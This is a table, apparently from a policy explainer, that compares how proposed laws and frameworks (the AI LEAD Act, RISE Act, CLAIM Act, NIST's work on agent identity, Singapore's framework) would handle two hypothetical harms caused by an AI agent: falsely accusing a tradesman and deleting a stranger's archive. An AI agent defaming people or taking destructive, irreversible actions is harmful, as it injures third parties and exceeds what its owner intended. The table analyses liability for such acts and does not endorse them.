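
The table describes each proposal as if it had become law, or taken effect as guidance, in its current form. Existing claims against the agent's owner would mostly remain available under each proposal.

| Proposal | Harm A: false accusation, $40,000 of lost work | Harm B: deleted archive, $3,000 to restore |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Could reach it. The harness developer or model provider pays if the tradesman proves a defect or carelessness and gets past Section 230. | Could reach it. The harness developer or model provider pays, and the owner may have to if the developer can't. |
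| AI Agent Accountability Act | Doesn't reach it, because nobody hacked the forum. | Probably doesn't reach it, because the login allowed the deletion. |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Reaches it only if financial or reputational loss counts as harm. The developer would pay. | More likely to reach it, if lost data counts. The developer would pay without proof of carelessness. |
| RISE Act | Doesn't reach it. The owner isn't a professional serving a client. | Doesn't reach it, for the same reason. |
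| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Doesn't reach it. The forum is too small, and the tradesman couldn't sue. | Might prevent it through narrower permissions on a large platform, but wouldn't compensate the stranger. |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Could help identify the owner. Pays nothing. | Could prove that an agent sent the command. Pays nothing. |
| Singapore's framework | Could be evidence of what care required. Pays nothing. | Stronger evidence, because deletion is irreversible. Pays nothing. |
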